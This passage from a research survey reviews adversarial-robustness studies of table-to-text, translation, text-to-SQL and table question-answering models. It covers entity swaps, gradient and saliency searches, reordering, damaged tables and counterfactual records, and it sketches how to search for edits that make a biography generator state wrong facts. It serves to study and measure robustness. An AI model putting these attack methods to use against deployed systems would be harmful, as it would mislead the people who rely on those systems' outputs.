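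Burnyshev, Kostenok and Zaytsev (2023) later tested attacks on Transformers in *Machine Translation Models Stand Strong in the Face of Adversarial Attacks*, comparing how much the source and the translation changed. In most cases, the two changed by about the same amount. At the best setting of each attack, the translation's chrF fell further than the source's by 0.25 for simulated typing errors and by 0.13 for a gradient attack. On a measure designed to compare meanings, the gaps were 0.06 and zero.

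Burnyshev and colleagues infer that translation models are only slightly vulnerable, and less so than classifiers. Their results support the first claim for translation as a whole, since a good translator's output would also change roughly in proportion to the input. However, they attacked no classifiers, so the second claim depends on other people's work. In a biography, a proportionate change in output is a poor guarantee of accuracy, because changing two digits can make a birth year wrong.

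A fairer comparison would use the same definition of failure for both kinds of model. Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard (2023), in *A Classification-Guided Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation*, came close to this by applying a classifier to a translation model's output. They edited English film reviews and news texts, translated them into French or German, and counted an attack as successful if the translation's class changed, for example from negative to positive. A second classifier, which played no part in the search for edits, determined whether the class had changed.

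By this standard, the older attacks did poorly. The nearest-neighbour search and an adapted version of *Seq2Sick* changed the class in about 2 to 13% of cases, although they often changed the translation substantially. Sadrizadeh and colleagues then adapted two gradient-free attacks on text classifiers, which remove words one at a time to see which matter most, then replace those with similar words. Requiring both a large change in the translation and a clear lead for the wrong class raised the success rate to between 7 and 41%. One edit changed "a solidly entertaining little film" to "a solidly goofy little film". In the French translation, the film then became "complètement dégueulasse" (completely disgusting).

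A changed class might mean only that the attack had fooled the classifier, so native or highly proficient French speakers rated the sentiment of 80 successful cases. Sadrizadeh and colleagues report 71.3% agreement and conclude that the attack mostly affected the translation model. There is some doubt about this conclusion because they describe the figure as agreement with the labels in the dataset. If those are the labels of the original reviews, 71.3% of the translations had kept their sentiment and the attack had usually fooled the classifier.

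When Sadrizadeh and colleagues allowed the attack to exploit either part, the success rate rose considerably and the translations changed less. This fits the idea that the classifier is the weaker part, but a system with two parts also has more ways to fail. None of these experiments compares attacks on a classifier and a generator using the same inputs and number of edits, so the claim that generators are more robust is still unproven. The success rate for the same kind of model ranged from 2% to 100%, depending largely on what the researchers counted as a failure.

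### Swapping names in a table classifier

One classification task for tables is column-type annotation, in which a model reads a table and labels the kind of thing a column contains. For example, a column of tennis players should get the labels "athlete" and "person". In *Adversarial Attacks on Tables with Entity Swap*, Koleva, Ringsquandl and Tresp (2023) attacked TURL, a language model trained on tables, by replacing the names in a column.

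The method needs the model's scores but not its parameters. It masks one name at a time and records how far the logits of the correct labels drop. If masking "Rafael Nadal" causes the largest drop, his name is the most important in the column. The method then ranks the names and replaces a chosen share of them, starting with the most important. Each replacement must belong to the same class as the original, such as athlete, so that the correct labels stay the same. Among the names that qualify, the method picks the one whose vector is least similar to the original's.

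The F1 score fell steadily. This score combines precision (the share of assigned labels that are correct) with recall (the share of correct labels that the model assigns).

| Names replaced | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 88.9 | 90.5 | 87.2 |
| 20% | 83.4 | 90.3 | 77.8 |
| 40% | 72.0 | 87.9 | 60.9 |
| 60% | 55.3 | 80.4 | 42.1 |
| 80% | 39.9 | 67.7 | 28.4 |
| 100% | 26.5 | 50.8 | 17.9 |

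Recall fell much faster than precision, so the model mostly missed correct labels rather than adding wrong ones. With a fifth of the names replaced, the labels it gave were still about as reliable as before. A biography generator can likewise omit a fact or state a wrong one.

The largest drop comes from replacing the whole column, so it should not count as the effect of a small edit. Part of it also comes from unfamiliar names, because Koleva and colleagues used only replacements that were absent from the training data for the results in the table. They found that 61% of the people and 81% of the sports teams in the dataset appeared in both the training and the test data, so the high original score partly reflects names the model was trained on. Searching for the most important names to replace lowered F1 by about 3% more than choosing names at random, and dissimilar replacements did more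 harm than random ones.

Koleva and colleagues also replaced column headings with synonyms and tested a version of TURL that reads only the headings. Its F1 score fell from 90.2 to 78.4 when a fifth of the headings were replaced and to 51.2 when all were. Some of the new headings may not have been equivalent, because a synonym finder can miss a word's meaning in a table.

### Between a label and a biography

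Text-to-SQL models turn a question about a table into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. Their output is a sequence, as in text generation, but a strict test can mark it right or wrong, as in classification. When the input is edited, the correct query can change to match.

For the ADVETA benchmark in *Towards Robustness of Text-to-SQL Models Against Natural and Realistic Adversarial Table Perturbation*, Pi, Wang and colleagues (2022) had five annotators edit the tables without changing the questions. One kind of edit renames a column, for example from "Citizenship" to "Nationality", which changes the correct query. The other kind adds a related column, such as "Instructor Name" beside "Student Name", and leaves the correct query the same. In both cases, the testers know the correct query before they run the model.

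The annotators looked for names that make sense to people but might mislead a model, and no program searched for the most harmful ones. A renamed column had to keep its meaning in that table. "Tallness" could replace a student's "height", but "altitude" could not, because people don't use that word for a person's height. For each test, Pi and colleagues drew at random from about three candidates per column, and they repeated the test five times. Searching the same candidates for the ones that most harmed a particular model would have found drops in performance at least as large.

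| Model (dataset) | Original | Columns renamed | Columns added |
|---|---|---|---|
| DuoRAT (Spider) | 69.9 | 23.8 | 36.4 |
| ETA (Spider) | 70.8 | 27.6 | 39.9 |
| SQLova (WikiSQL) | 81.6 | 27.2 | 66.2 |
| CESQL (WikiSQL) | 84.3 | 52.2 | 71.2 |
| SQUALL (WTQ) | 44.1 | 22.8 | 32.9 |

The scores are percentages of queries that exactly match the correct one. Across all models and datasets, renaming lowered scores by an average of 53.1% of their original value, and adding columns lowered them by 25.6%. The models date from 2019 to 2021, so these results are weak evidence about current systems.

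In one example, a question asked for the names and citizenships of the students with the top three scores. When the annotators renamed the "Citizenship" column "Nationality", the query left it out. When they instead added "Instructor Name" and "Grade" columns, the query also selected the instructors and sorted by grade instead of score. The first error is an omission, and the second resembles a side-effect error, because the new columns changed parts of the query that should have stayed the same.

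Pi and colleagues also tested whether the models failed to connect the question's words with the right columns. When they gave ETA the correct connections, its score rose from 27.6 to 55.7 with renamed columns and from 39.9 to 71.3 with added columns. With the same help, it scored 75.2 on the original tables. Finding the right column therefore accounted for most of the difficulty with added columns, but only part of it with renamed ones. Even with the correct columns marked, ETA often chose a column whose name looked more like the question's words.

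### The same swap in a biography

The attack of Koleva and colleagues is valid because its swaps leave the correct output unchanged, which does not hold for text generation. Replacing one athlete with another does not change the correct label of a column, but the same swap in the name field of an infobox is a fact-changing edit, and a faithful biography must use the new name.

The search needs a different loss because an edit that changes a fact makes the old biography incorrect. The methods of Michel and colleagues and of Dong and colleagues both lower the probability of a fixed correct output. A search that lowered the old biography's probability would count it as a success when the model correctly followed the new record.

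The attacker could still use the gradient and the dot product by applying them to selected output tokens. To find a retained value, the attacker would look for a new birth year that keeps the probability of "1931" as high as possible. To find a side-effect error, they would look for one that lowers the probability of "chemist" or "Graz". Both targets are fixed in advance, so one backward pass for each is enough to rank all the possible years. The attacker would then run the model on the best candidates and check every field of the output. If the edited record gives 1913 and the output is "Anna Keller (born 12 March 1931) was a physicist from Graz", one edit has caused both errors.

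## How much do small edits damage text generated from tables?

Few researchers have attacked table-to-text models directly. In *Precisely the Point*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2022) attacked a BART model they had fine-tuned on WIKIPERSON biographies. They edited a sample of 2,000 test records and measured how much the generated text deteriorated. They ran the same attack on models for news summaries and dialogue, so the three tasks can be compared.

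The search uses BART's outputs and probabilities but no gradients. It begins by ranking the words of the record by how much each one matters to the reference text:

salience of a word = score(reference | record) − score(reference | record without the word)

The score is higher when BART is more likely to produce the reference from that input. If the reference gives Anna Keller's birth year, deleting "1931" from her record should lower the score sharply, so "1931" would rank near the top.

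The search then goes through the words in that order and tries replacing each with its ten nearest neighbours in the model's vector space, one at a time. After each replacement, BART generates a new biography, and the search computes its BLEU score against the reference. The search keeps the first neighbour that lowers BLEU and moves on to the next word. It stops when BLEU reaches 0 or the edit distance exceeds 30. The edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that separate the edited record from the original.

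Wu and colleagues set this limit to help preserve meaning. If the limit is 30 characters, the search could change only a small part of a news article, but it could replace almost all of the four values in Keller's record, which total 35 characters.

The procedure also skips any record whose original biography has a BLEU score below 0.5, but it is unclear whether that score is out of 1 or 100. If it is out of 1, the cutoff is equivalent to 50 out of 100, well above BART's average of 31.30 on the full WIKIPERSON test set, and the search may have left much of the sample unedited. If it is out of 100, the cutoff excludes almost no records. Unedited records would lower the average measured damage, so the averages are harder to interpret without knowing the scale.

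### The drop in scores

PARENT precision measures roughly how much of the generated text is supported by the table or the reference, and recall measures how much of the content in the table and reference the text mentions. For summaries, ROUGE-L measures overlap with a reference, while FactCC and QuestEval automatically measure agreement with the article. Perplexity is higher when a model finds a text less likely, so lower is better. The last line gives the percentage of dialogues in which the model's top-ranked reply was consistent with the conversation.

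| Task and measure | Original input | Edited input | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies: PARENT precision | 57.61 | 54.01 | −6.2% |
| Biographies: PARENT recall | 97.54 | 93.17 | −4.5% |
| Biographies: PARENT F1 | 71.56 | 67.19 | −6.1% |
| Summaries: ROUGE-L | 35.96 | 32.83 | −8.7% |
| Summaries: FactCC | 16.74 | 14.18 | −15.3% |
| Summaries: QuestEval | 43.46 | 41.20 | −5.2% |
| Dialogue: perplexity of the human reply | 10.30 | 12.01 | +16.6% |
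| Dialogue: consistent reply ranked first | 37.64 | 35.62 | −5.4% |

All these changes are statistically significant, but they don't show which task is the most fragile. FactCC and QuestEval were used to score the same summaries, yet one score fell three times as much as the other in relative terms. FactCC also started very low, so its 15% drop is only 2.6 points, less than the 3.6 points of precision lost on the biographies.

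For the biographies, precision was already more than 42 points below a perfect score before any edit, and the drop after editing is small by comparison. Some of that gap may come from differences in wording, but BART also adds many details that the records do not support. Wu and colleagues report no comparison with randomly chosen swaps, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from the search and how much from replacing words at all.

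### Did the edits preserve the facts?

Wu and colleagues follow Michel and colleagues in requiring that an adversarial edit preserve the meaning of the input. For the news articles, they used a classifier to check whether the edited sentences were consistent with the originals, and got a score of 83.6 out of 100. They give no such figure for tables. Their appendix explains that tables are hard to modify without changing their meaning, which is a good reason to doubt that the table edits preserved it.

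Michel and colleagues count an attack as successful when the similarity between the original and edited inputs, added to the relative drop in output quality, exceeds 1. As a rough guide, a 6.2% drop in precision would count as a success only if similarity exceeded 0.938. Changing two digits of Keller's birth year lowers similarity to 0.939 on the character-based measure they preferred. A search that replaces several values in a short record would usually lower it below 0.938.

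A more serious problem is that the score used to choose which swaps to keep compares each new biography with the old reference. BLEU therefore falls when BART copies a changed fact correctly, but not when it keeps the old value. As a result, the method tends to collect edits that BART reproduced correctly and discard those where it kept the old value.

The appendix prints two attacked records, those of the Polish musician Adam Darski and the French entomologist Achille Raffray.

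| Record | Field | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darski | first name | Adam | Damien |
| Darski | birth month | June | April |
| Darski | band | Behemoth | Dream |
| Raffray | first name | Achille | Jacopo |
| Raffray | occupation | Diplomat | Albright |
| Raffray | birth month | October | June |
| Raffray | death month | September | Ninth |

Only the last swap could be seen as a change of form. "Albright" is probably close to "Diplomat" in BART's vector space because Madeleine Albright was the American secretary of state, but it isn't an occupation. BART copied all seven new values, writing for example that Raffray "became an Albright". Neither biography contains a retained value.

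Both biographies generated after the edits contain statements that the records don't support, but so did the biographies that BART generated before the edits. The biography generated from Darski's original record stated that his father and brother, both named Jan Darski, had formed Behemoth in the early 2000s. The one generated after the edit stated that Dream was formed in Gdynia in 1999. Neither record includes any information about how the band began, and the second invention is arguably milder.

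Raffray's case is worse. His record has no birthplace, but BART said he was born in Paris before the edit and in Rio de Janeiro after it. The second biography also said, without support in the record, that he studied at two Parisian institutions and belonged to an astronomical society. The edit does seem to have made BART invent more. But neither example counts as a successful attack if that requires a faithful output before the edit and an unfaithful one after it.

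PARENT scores don't show how common such cases are. Wu and colleagues' formula scores the new biography against the edited record, so a correctly copied "Damien" counts as supported. But PARENT also compares short sequences of words with the old reference, and a sequence that includes "Damien" no longer matches. Even a fully faithful biography could therefore lose some precision. The drop from 57.61 to 54.01 combines this effect with real errors, so it can't be read as a count of false statements.

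The summaries include a clearer factual error. One article's opening mentioned "The Hangzhou Internet Court", and BART's summary correctly placed the court in China. The attack removed "Hangzhou" from the opening and changed "trial" to "experiment" later in the article. BART then placed the court in South Korea, although the article still mentioned Hangzhou, Beijing and China. Other edits to articles changed the meaning more than Wu and colleagues suggest. They count a change from "aeroplane" to "aeroplanes" as preserving the meaning, but the plural gave BART some reason to report that two aeroplanes had crashed. BART also added, without any reason to, that one of them landed on its roof.

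### Reordering the record

Shuffling the fields of a record usually changes no facts, so the original reference text remains valid and any drop in score is due to the model. *Table-to-text Generation by Structure-aware Seq2seq Learning* (2017) describes an early test on WikiBio, with infobox fields such as name, birth date, occupation and spouse in random order. All three neural models did worse. The most robust, which was designed to capture the table's structure, lost only 0.61 BLEU points and ended at 44.28. But the training records were also shuffled, so the result shows that a regular order helps a model learn. It doesn't measure how well a model trained on ordered records handles an unexpected order.

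In *Exploring Structural Encoding for Data-to-Text Generation*, Mahapatra and Garain (2021) tested an encoder-decoder with extra connections meant to make it less sensitive to the order of its input records. They shuffled only the test records, using five random shuffles each of WikiBio and E2E, a collection of restaurant descriptions. Scores were still lower than with the original order.

*Robust (Controlled) Table-to-Text Generation with Structure-Aware Equivariance Learning* applies a stronger version of this test to T5. It uses ToTTo, a dataset for the task of writing a sentence about highlighted cells in a Wikipedia table. The test shuffles each table's rows and columns and transposes the table, turning rows into columns, while keeping the relations between the cells the same.

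| Model and data | Measure | Original order | Changed order | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahapatra and Garain's model, WikiBio | BLEU | 46.5 | 42.1 | −9.5% |
| Mahapatra and Garain's model, WikiBio | PARENT | 54.0 | 49.3 | −8.7% |
| Mahapatra and Garain's model, E2E | BLEU | 67.5 | 63.7 | −5.6% |
| Mahapatra and Garain's model, E2E | PARENT | 71.6 | 68.2 | −4.7% |
| T5-small, ToTTo | BLEU | 45.7 | 42.3 | −7.4% |
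| T5-base, ToTTo | BLEU | 47.4 | 42.9 | −9.5% |

These losses from shuffling are about as large as those Wu and colleagues found by searching for harmful edits, and on WikiBio the loss in PARENT is larger. A model can lose 5 to 10% of its score even when nobody has changed a fact or looked for a harmful edit. The models and datasets differ, so the comparison doesn't show that shuffling is the stronger attack.

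The edits lowered T5's BLEU score more on tables that also occurred in its training data. T5-base lost 5.1 points on those tables and 3.8 on the rest. The smaller model, T5-small, lost less on both, at 4.4 and 2.3 points. Part of the original score evidently came from memorized tables in their usual layout.

A change in wording can lower BLEU, but one example shows that a table's layout can also affect the facts in the output. A simplified table lists three films from 1992 and the role that the actor Stephen Chow played in each. From the original layout, T5 matched Sung Sai Kit with the right film, *Justice, My Foot!*, but assigned So Chan to *Royal Tramp* instead of *King of Beggars*. From the new layout, it listed the films and roles together as if they were all films, and wrote that Chow appeared "as Sung Sai Kit in So Chan". Every name came from the table, but T5 combined them incorrectly.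 It made errors with both layouts, so the new one aggravated an existing weakness.

This kind of confusion is less likely in an infobox with one value per field. If Keller's occupation moves above her birthplace, "chemist" still follows "occupation" in the flattened line. But the move changes each value's position and neighbours, and both can affect the encoder's vectors.

Mille, Dhole and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Construction of Evaluation Suites for Natural Language Generation Datasets*, tested reordering more widely. They fine-tuned four sizes of mT5, a multilingual version of T5, ranging from 300 million to 3.7 billion parameters. They then shuffled the order of the triples, table cells or other components in about 500 inputs from each of several data-to-text datasets, including WebNLG, E2E and ToTTo. Most quality scores fell significantly, while the outputs used a wider range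 of words. Mille and colleagues suspect that the models relied more on their general knowledge of language and less on the input, which would make unsupported statements more likely.

The evidence for this explanation is mixed. A measure of overlap between outputs and inputs fell in the paper's main analysis of scrambling but rose in many cases in the extended results. BLEURT, a trained measure of similarity in meaning, also did not follow the general decline. According to the paper, this may be because BLEURT's training included similar disturbances. Another possibility is that some outputs changed more in wording than in content.

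Row and column order also affects question answering, where the result is tested more strictly. *TableFormer* (Yang, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) found that the best earlier models' performance fell by 4 to 6% when rows and columns moved but the correct answer stayed the same. *FREB-TQA* (2024) found that shuffling columns did more harm than shuffling rows, and that large language models were more sensitive to both than systems built for table question answering. The position of the row containing the answer also strongly affected the results.

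### Misspelt values and renamed fields

Mille and colleagues also simulated typing errors, such as "chesp" for "cheap", at two rates. They added these errors to inputs for summarisation, text simplification and dialogue, but not to tables. Quality scores fell again, and the vocabulary of the outputs grew as it had after scrambling. This suggests that typing errors in records would do harm too, but not how much.

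The correct way to handle a misspelling in a table is less obvious, because the misspelled name can itself be valid, as when "Keller" becomes "Kellner". A faithful model should copy "Kellner", and silently restoring "Keller" would be risky even if it happened to be right.

For WebNLG, Mille and colleagues replaced numbers in the input with random ones in a similar range, so 54 could become any number up to 100. The output should then state the new number, although they describe their edits as leaving the expected output unchanged. Unless they also changed the reference texts, the drop in scores is as hard to interpret as the one Wu and colleagues measured.

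An edit may also introduce a value that the model has never seen. On WebNLG, the second-smallest mT5 scored 66.24 BLEU on the validation data but 42.17 on the test data, and scores were consistently lower when the input contained elements absent from training. The drop from validation to test is far larger than the losses from reordering above. The two sets differ in other ways, but a rare name introduced by an edit could damage the text simply because the name is unfamiliar to the model.

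Renamed fields are another untested risk for text generators. Wu and colleagues' search treats field names as ordinary words and could replace them, but both attacks they print changed only values. In the nearest measurement, by Pi and colleagues, text-to-SQL models lost about half their score when annotators renamed columns. A biography generator might suffer less, since "12 March 1931" is recognisable as a date under any heading. But only the field name shows whether it is a date of birth or death, or whether "Graz" is a place of birth or death.

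### Damaged tables and newer language models

Most of these results concern encoder-decoders from before 2023. More recently, in May 2026, Dutta, Nigam and colleagues tested several language models on questions that required exact answers (*An Empirical Investigation of Robustness in Large Language Models under Tabular Distortions*, 2026). They damaged Wikipedia tables in ways that often happen during scanning, copying or data entry, but made sure that a person could still work out the original answer. The final set had 506 questions.

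The results below are for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 when they received the table as text and could not run code.

| Damage to the table | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 88.0% |
| All types together | 60.9% | 72.5% |
| Look-alike characters, such as S for 5 | 66.3% | 67.0% |
| Labels that don't fit their values | 59.4% | 75.0% |
| Rows shifted sideways | 85.7% | 98.2% |
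| Columns shifted up or down | 26.2% | 37.7% |

Overall accuracy fell by about 21 points for GPT-5.4 and 16 for Opus 4.6. Random damage would probably cause smaller losses, because Dutta and colleagues kept only cases in which the damage affected how to reach the answer. Each type of damage was also tested on different questions. Opus 4.6 did better on tables with sideways shifts than on undamaged tables as a whole, which must be because the questions were easier. The figure for mismatched labels is based on only about 32 questions.

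Even so, the weakness with vertical shifts is hard to dismiss. If the values in Keller's infobox moved down one row, her name would be beside "birth date" and "12 March 1931" beside "birth place". A person would see at once what had happened, but both models gave wrong answers more often than right ones when larger tables were shifted in a comparable way.

Including a warning in the prompt about possible damage raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on look-alike characters from 66.3% to 79.2%. The model could therefore have avoided many of its earlier mistakes, but it did not make the necessary correction by default. The same warning did not help with vertical shifts, where accuracy fell from 26.2% to 23.0%.

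Dutta and colleagues observed that models often overlooked the damage or discarded inconsistent entries instead of repairing them. Overlooking the damage could put a wrong date into an otherwise fluent biography, and discarding the entry could leave the date out. The accuracy figures for table questions can't be converted into error rates for biographies. A biography may be easier because it mostly repeats values, while many table questions require counting or comparing them, but it may also be harder because it has to get several fields right at once.

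## What happens when names, dates and places are replaced by others of the same kind?

The scores in Wu and colleagues' attack on BART depended partly on outdated reference texts. Entity-swapped test sets avoid this problem. Researchers replace the names, dates and places in a record with others of the same type, and a rater compares each generated text with the new record alone. The new record is called a counterfactual input if the replacements are real and a fictional input if they are invented.

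### Same structure, different entities

Axelsson and Skantze (2023), in *Using Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Natural Language Generation from Knowledge Graphs*, introduced the method to test whether ChatGPT writes worse texts from facts that contradict what it learned in training. They drew small sets of connected triples about people from Wikidata and made two altered copies of each set. The copies change only the entities and keep every relation and every link between triples. Sedoc, Mille and colleagues (2025), in *The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation*, illustrate the three versions with a single fact.

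| Version | Triple |
|---|---|
| Factual | (Barack Obama, birthYear, 1961) |
| Counterfactual | (Lady Gaga, birthYear, 1961) |
| Fictional | (Wonyer Lator, birthYear, 4397) |

For a counterfactual copy, a program looks up the Wikidata class of each entity and picks another member of that class at random, so a person replaces a person and a city replaces a city. For a fictional copy, Axelsson and Skantze asked GPT-3 to invent members of the class. Random dates would often make people die before they were born, so the program sorts the new dates into the same order as the originals. Sorting does not help with dates inside names. One counterfactual person, born in 1975, took part in a sporting event of 1970, and a faithful text has to repeat such contradictions.

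Unlike the single edits to Anna Keller's record, these swaps usually change the person's name too, so the value a model might wrongly write from memory is the new person's. If the record gave Lady Gaga a different birth year and the model wrote 1986, her real one, it would have replaced the record's value with a memorised one.

The swaps are also chosen at random rather than to do the most harm, so the results measure a model's ordinary behaviour, which may be far from its worst. Suppose one swap in a hundred makes a model state a wrong birth year. A random test set would show an error rate of about 1%, but an attacker who could try 100 swaps on the same record would have a 63% chance of finding at least one that causes the error, if the swaps succeed or fail independently.

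### A first test on ChatGPT

Axelsson and Skantze generated texts from 70 sets of seven triples, each in all three versions. They first asked crowd workers whether each text stated, left out or contradicted each triple, but the workers hardly agreed (Fleiss' κ = 0.016), so Axelsson and Skantze checked the texts themselves. They also counted the texts that contained extra information.

| Input | Triples stated | Left out | Contradicted | Texts with additions |
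|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 471 | 2 | 17 | 12 of 70 |
| Counterfactual | 470 | 8 | 12 | 10 of 70 |
| Fictional | 468 | 13 | 9 | 9 of 70 |

The total number of faulty triples barely changed, at 19, 20 and 22 out of 490. The counterfactual texts contained fewer contradictions than the factual ones, but more omissions. More contradictions would be expected if ChatGPT had been overriding the records with its own knowledge. In the pairwise tests, only the factual and fictional versions differed significantly.

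Axelsson and Skantze conclude that a model's knowledge of the facts affects how likely it is to misstate them or leave them out. Their figures support this for omissions, which were rare when the facts were real. The evidence on misstatements is weaker. With 70 texts per version, the test could have detected only a large difference in additions. Typical additions were unfounded remarks that a person was "survived by" a spouse or child, and these appeared with all three kinds of input.

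### Seven systems and human raters

The GEM (Generation, Evaluation and Metrics) initiative used the same method on a larger scale in its 2024 shared task, a competition in which every team processes the same inputs. One half of the task used the 2020 WebNLG test set, which had been online for more than three years, and the other used newly collected Wikidata triples about people (Mille, Sedoc and colleagues, 2024, *The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation and Summarization*). Each half had a factual, a counterfactual and a fictional dataset. For human rating, the organisers drew 180 records from each of the six datasets, 30 of each size from two to seven triples.

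The human evaluation results appeared in 2025. At least two crowd workers, who had passed a qualification test, rated each text from 1 to 7 on four criteria. The most relevant is "no additions", which measures whether the text contains only information from the record. Raters were told to ignore whether the information was true. The scores below are for English and combine both halves, except for the last system, which took part only in the WebNLG half.

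| System | How it writes | Factual | Counterfactual | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaarLST | prompted language models, with similar examples | 5.88 | 5.33 | 5.76 |
| DipInfo-UniTo | Mistral-7B, in several steps | 5.82 | 5.54 | 5.43 |
| DCU-NLG-PBN | fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 5.52 | 5.09 | 5.32 |
| RDFpyrealb | hand-written rules | 5.27 | 5.19 | 5.25 |
| OSU CompLing | fine-tuned Llama 2 | 4.91 | 4.49 | 4.28 |
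| DCU-NLG-Small | hand-written rules, then T5 | 4.63 | 4.06 | 4.24 |
| DCU-ADAPT-modPB | Flan-T5, then GPT-4 | 5.82 | 5.29 | 5.73 |

Only two of these systems contain an encoder-decoder, and neither uses it alone to turn the record into text. In DCU-NLG-Small, rules produce a plain text, which T5 rewrites to be more fluent. In DCU-ADAPT-modPB, Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, orders and groups the triples, and GPT-4 writes the sentences. The competition is therefore indirect evidence about the models that Wu and colleagues attacked.

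All seven systems scored lower on counterfactual records than on factual ones. Sedoc and colleagues tested the differences between systems for significance, but not the differences between kinds of record. Still, seven systems would rarely all score lower by chance. Three of the systems also produced Spanish texts, which different raters scored, and these scored 0.28 to 0.48 points lower on counterfactual records. This only partly confirms the English result, because two of the three systems machine-translated their English texts, along with any errors in them.

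A loss of half a point can't be converted into a number of false statements, because the scores are impressions of quality. The same raters gave the human-written WebNLG texts only 5.05 for "no additions", less than the 5.41 that RDFpyrealb received for the same factual dataset.

Raters may have caused some of the loss by marking down texts that match the record but sound false, such as one that gives Lady Gaga's birth year as 1961. RDFpyrealb helps test this because its rules insert whatever value they receive. It lost nothing in the WebNLG half and 0.18 points in the Wikidata half. If raters had only been marking down false-sounding content, RDFpyrealb should have lost about as much as the other systems, so a good part of their losses probably reflects real faults in their texts.

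The comparison with DCU-NLG-Small supports the same conclusion. The factual and counterfactual records contain the same relations, so the system's rules should handle both equally well, yet it lost 0.57 points, the most of any system. The most likely cause is the T5 step, which could turn an unusual sentence into a more familiar one. However, the two systems use different rule engines, and nobody rated DCU-NLG-Small's texts before T5 rewrote them.

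Clumsy wording may also have contributed to the drop in "no additions" scores. The grammar scores of all six systems with a neural component fell too, for example from 5.54 to 4.97 for OSU CompLing, and Sedoc and colleagues think how well a text read probably influenced the raters' accuracy scores. Scores for "no omissions" fell less than those for "no additions" in every system, by 0.27 points for SaarLST and 0.05 for DipInfo-UniTo.

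Fictional records help to separate the effect of memorised facts from other causes. A model cannot have memorised anything about Wonyer Lator, so a lower score on fictional records must come from something else, such as unfamiliar names or odd combinations of facts. Among the five neural systems that took part in both halves, scores fell by an average of 0.45 points on counterfactual records and 0.35 on fictional ones. Most of the loss therefore occurred even when there were no memorised facts to interfere.

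The systems varied widely around that average. SaarLST lost 0.55 points on counterfactual records but only 0.12 on fictional ones, as one would expect if knowledge of the real entities caused the drop. OSU CompLing and DipInfo-UniTo did worse on fictional records. OSU CompLing's result is surprising because its team had used GPT-4 to produce training examples of all three kinds.

### Newer models and local facts

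Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (September 2026) found a much smaller effect in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*. They started from questions that native Czech and Slovak speakers had written about local topics in Wikipedia. One language model turned each question and its answer into triples, and another labelled the type of each entity. They then made the counterfactual records by randomly swapping entities of the same type. The collection has 2,847 records, each with one to nine triples. Of these records, 1,023 are factual, 912 counterfactual and 912 fictional.

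Some swaps produce very strange records. In one, a woman named Kateřina Bobková-Valentová is the brother of Saint Wenceslas. In another, the northernmost national park in the Czech Republic is named "main railway station building in Prague".

Nine open-weight, decoder-only models, the smallest with 1.7 billion parameters, each wrote one text per record in each of four languages: English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a Slavic language with about 25,000 speakers in Germany. The models were instructed to use only the given facts and to copy all numbers and dates exactly. An LLM judge, Kimi K3, rated the faithfulness of the 102,492 texts from 1 to 5. The averages below cover the 912 records that exist in all three versions.

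| Models | Factual | Fictional | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two large | 4.94 | 4.92 | 4.92 |
| Four medium | 4.78 | 4.76 | 4.73 |
| Three small | 3.80 | 3.75 | 3.73 |
| All nine | 4.49 | 4.46 | 4.44 |

Before rounding, faithfulness ratings were 0.049 points lower for counterfactual records and 0.030 lower for fictional ones. With so many texts, even differences this small are statistically significant, but the language and the number of triples mattered far more. The average rating was 4.87 for English texts and 3.46 for Upper Sorbian texts, and it fell from 4.53 for records with a single triple to 4.36 for those with four or more. Counterfactual records also lowered fluency ratings by 0.071 points, which suggests that strange facts are awkward to put into words. A second LLM judge estimated the loss of faithfulness at 0.177 points, still a small part of the scale.

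### Did the models notice that the facts were false?

A false fact can conflict with what a model has learned only if the model has learned the true one. Kochelka and colleagues tested for this by asking each model to classify every record as factual, counterfactual or fictional. The small models were right 33 to 36% of the time, little better than the one third expected from guessing, and the best large model reached 54%. The models may therefore not have learned the true facts behind many of the swapped records.

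The classifications also allow a more direct test of whether classifying a record as counterfactual leads a model to make errors. Factual records scored 4.47 on average when the model classified them correctly and 4.34 when it misclassified them as counterfactual. Correctly classified counterfactual records scored almost the same, at 4.35. Lower scores were therefore tied more closely to the model's classification than to whether the record was true. But records that a model classifies as counterfactual may also be harder to express, which could explain their lower scores, and results varied by model. Five of the nine models scored lower on records they classified as counterfactual than on those they classified as factual, two scored higher, and two showed no clear difference.

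Averages over several models can misleadingly suggest that disbelieving a record lowers a model's score. Two of the three small models did better on records they called counterfactual than on those they called factual, but the three together scored lower on them, 3.44 against 3.88. This is partly because Gemma 4 E2B, the most faithful of the three, called 94% of all records factual and so raised the average of that group.

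The same caution applies to the types of error. Kochelka and colleagues grouped them by the label the model had given the record, whether or not it was right. The figures are percentages of all texts in each group, and one text can have several errors.

| Models and their label for the record | Wrong language or copied triples | Unsupported information | Reversed relation | Wrong relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
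| Large, factual | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Large, fictional | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Large, counterfactual | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Medium, factual | 4.9 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Medium, fictional | 1.7 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Medium, counterfactual | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Small, factual | 20.6 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Small, fictional | 23.7 | 12.8 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| Small, counterfactual | 34.6 | 7.2 | 2.9 | 6.1 |

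The large models made few errors of any kind, whether they labelled the record factual or fictional. The most common error in the small models was failing to write in the requested language, mainly when it was Upper Sorbian. In small and medium models, unsupported information was more common in texts from records they had labelled fictional. The highest rate, 12.8%, mostly reflects Tiny Aya, because it labelled 78% of all records fictional and the other two small models rarely did.

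### The Battle of White Mountain

A few of the errors leave little doubt about their cause. The Battle of White Mountain, fought near Prague in 1620, is one of the best-known events in Czech history. One counterfactual record dated it to 2013, but Llama 4 Scout, a medium model in this study, wrote 1620. This retained value appeared even though the prompt asked for every date exactly as given.

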